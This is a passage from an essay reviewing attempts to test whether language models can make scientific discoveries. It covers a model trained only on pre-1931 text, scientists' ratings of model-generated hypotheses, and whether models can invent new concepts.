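Several groups have begun to train models on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their own, the largest they know of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. The cutoff is too late for Hassabis's question, since the text includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity. But researchers could test whether the model can come up with later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. Levine and colleagues suggest this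 kind of test but don't report running one.

Levine and colleagues tested whether a model trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program. They put some example functions in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few, always with a single line of code or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that moved every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that moves them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. They think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but luck is also plausible with 100 attempts at such a small edit. Larger models of this kind did slightly better.

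Keeping later knowledge out of the training text was hard. Some documents have the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. As a result, the model learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president, and it learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The leaks can't be everywhere, because short descriptions of events after 1930 were harder for the model to predict than descriptions of earlier events, and the 1950s and 1960s were especially hard. But a few modern footnotes about curved spacetime might be enough to ruin the result of Hassabis's test.

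Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie* that the chat version could also have gained modern knowledge from the Claude models used to train it. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during training, and also trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Tests of rediscovery should therefore use the original version.

If such a model failed to discover relativity, we would learn very little, because nobody would expect a model of this size to produce a revolutionary theory even if it had read modern physics. It also learned from relatively little text. Llama 3 8B, which is smaller, learned from nearly 58 times as many tokens. Old text is also harder to learn from, because computers often misread scanned pages. In one comparison, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people, and simple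 corrections raised this to about 70%.

It is hard to test whether a model could have made a past discovery, because models get much of their ability from huge amounts of text, and most of that text was written after the discoveries researchers would like to use. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But in 2023, Patel was already asking why models at least that capable, with all of modern science in their training text, hadn't made a single discovery.

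Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, propose a way round this. They take a well-known scientific idea, remove the technical terms, and present the problem behind it as a puzzle, which lets them test the strongest models. But the idea appears many times in those models' training data, so a correct answer might only show that they recognised it.

### Ideas that scientists judged

Another approach is to ask models for ideas about current research and have experts judge them. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and used a model to extract each paper's question and the relevant background. They removed anything that gave away the paper's own hypotheses, then had 26 models propose hypotheses. Then 6,749 scientists rated ideas based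 on their own papers, usually five each, for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and whether they would adopt them.

The first half of the paper's title fits some models better than others. Models that answer without reasoning first tended to propose very similar hypotheses. Reasoning models proposed a wider range, but Bao and colleagues couldn't establish whether that range was narrower or wider than the scientists'.

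The second half concerns null hypotheses, which are claims that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, for example that a certain gene doesn't influence sleep. Scientists don't propose these often, but every model proposed them even less often, including two systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues' explanation is that scientists rarely publish negative results, so these seldom appear in the models' training data.

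This could be a handicap, because progress sometimes depends on rejecting a connection that everyone believes in. But the study measured what models propose when nobody asks them for a null hypothesis, and they may do much better when asked. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture spent most of its effort trying to show that this widely held belief was false.

The study also tested whether models can judge ideas, as the critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop would have to. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (0.35 at most), and they gave almost everything a middling score. A model with 14 billion weights did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel, where guessing would get 50%. For comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference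 papers agree on which is better 61% of the time.

Such a critic would improve the loop, but scientists' preferences are an imperfect guide to discovery. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and gave more than twice as much weight to whether an idea was probably true as to whether it was novel. A loop that kept only the ideas they wanted to adopt would therefore tend to discard the most unusual ones. Nobody tested the hypotheses by experiment, so some that scientists disliked may be correct.

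### Finding a rule and inventing a concept

Bao and colleagues argue that a system that draws only on published work is "condemned to recombination" and must collect new data to go further. Albert collects new data, although only in a simulation. Its findings depend on which hypotheses it can generate.

Suppose gravity in an invented world weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. A model that already has the concepts of force, distance and powers can list possible laws and test them. If it starts with 1,000 candidates and each experiment eliminates half of the remaining ones, it needs about ten experiments to narrow them to one. If the true law isn't on the list, further experiments will eliminate every candidate, and the model will have to come up with a different kind of law.

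Zahavy similarly accepts that a language model can choose among known explanations but denies that it can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. Neither Albert's success in chemistry nor Astra's success with games that involve gravity and moving guards refutes this claim, because a law can be false on Earth and still use only familiar concepts.

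The line isn't sharp, however, because people can usually describe a new concept in old words. The benzene ring, for example, is a chain of carbon atoms whose ends are joined. A long enough list of combinations of old terms might therefore already contain the new concept. With 1,000 basic terms, there are 10^15 ways to put five of them in order. About fifty experiments could in principle find the right one, if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. The hard part would be working out what each candidate predicts, as there are so many and most would be nonsense.

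A model therefore needs some sense of which unfamiliar combinations are worth considering. Training on existing science clearly provides this for problems that existing concepts can solve. Researchers could test whether such training also helps with concepts that science doesn't have yet by using a model trained on old texts, if they could make one strong enough. ARIA says it isn't sure about the common criticism that models can't invent new categories, and has asked other researchers to suggest experiments that could settle it.
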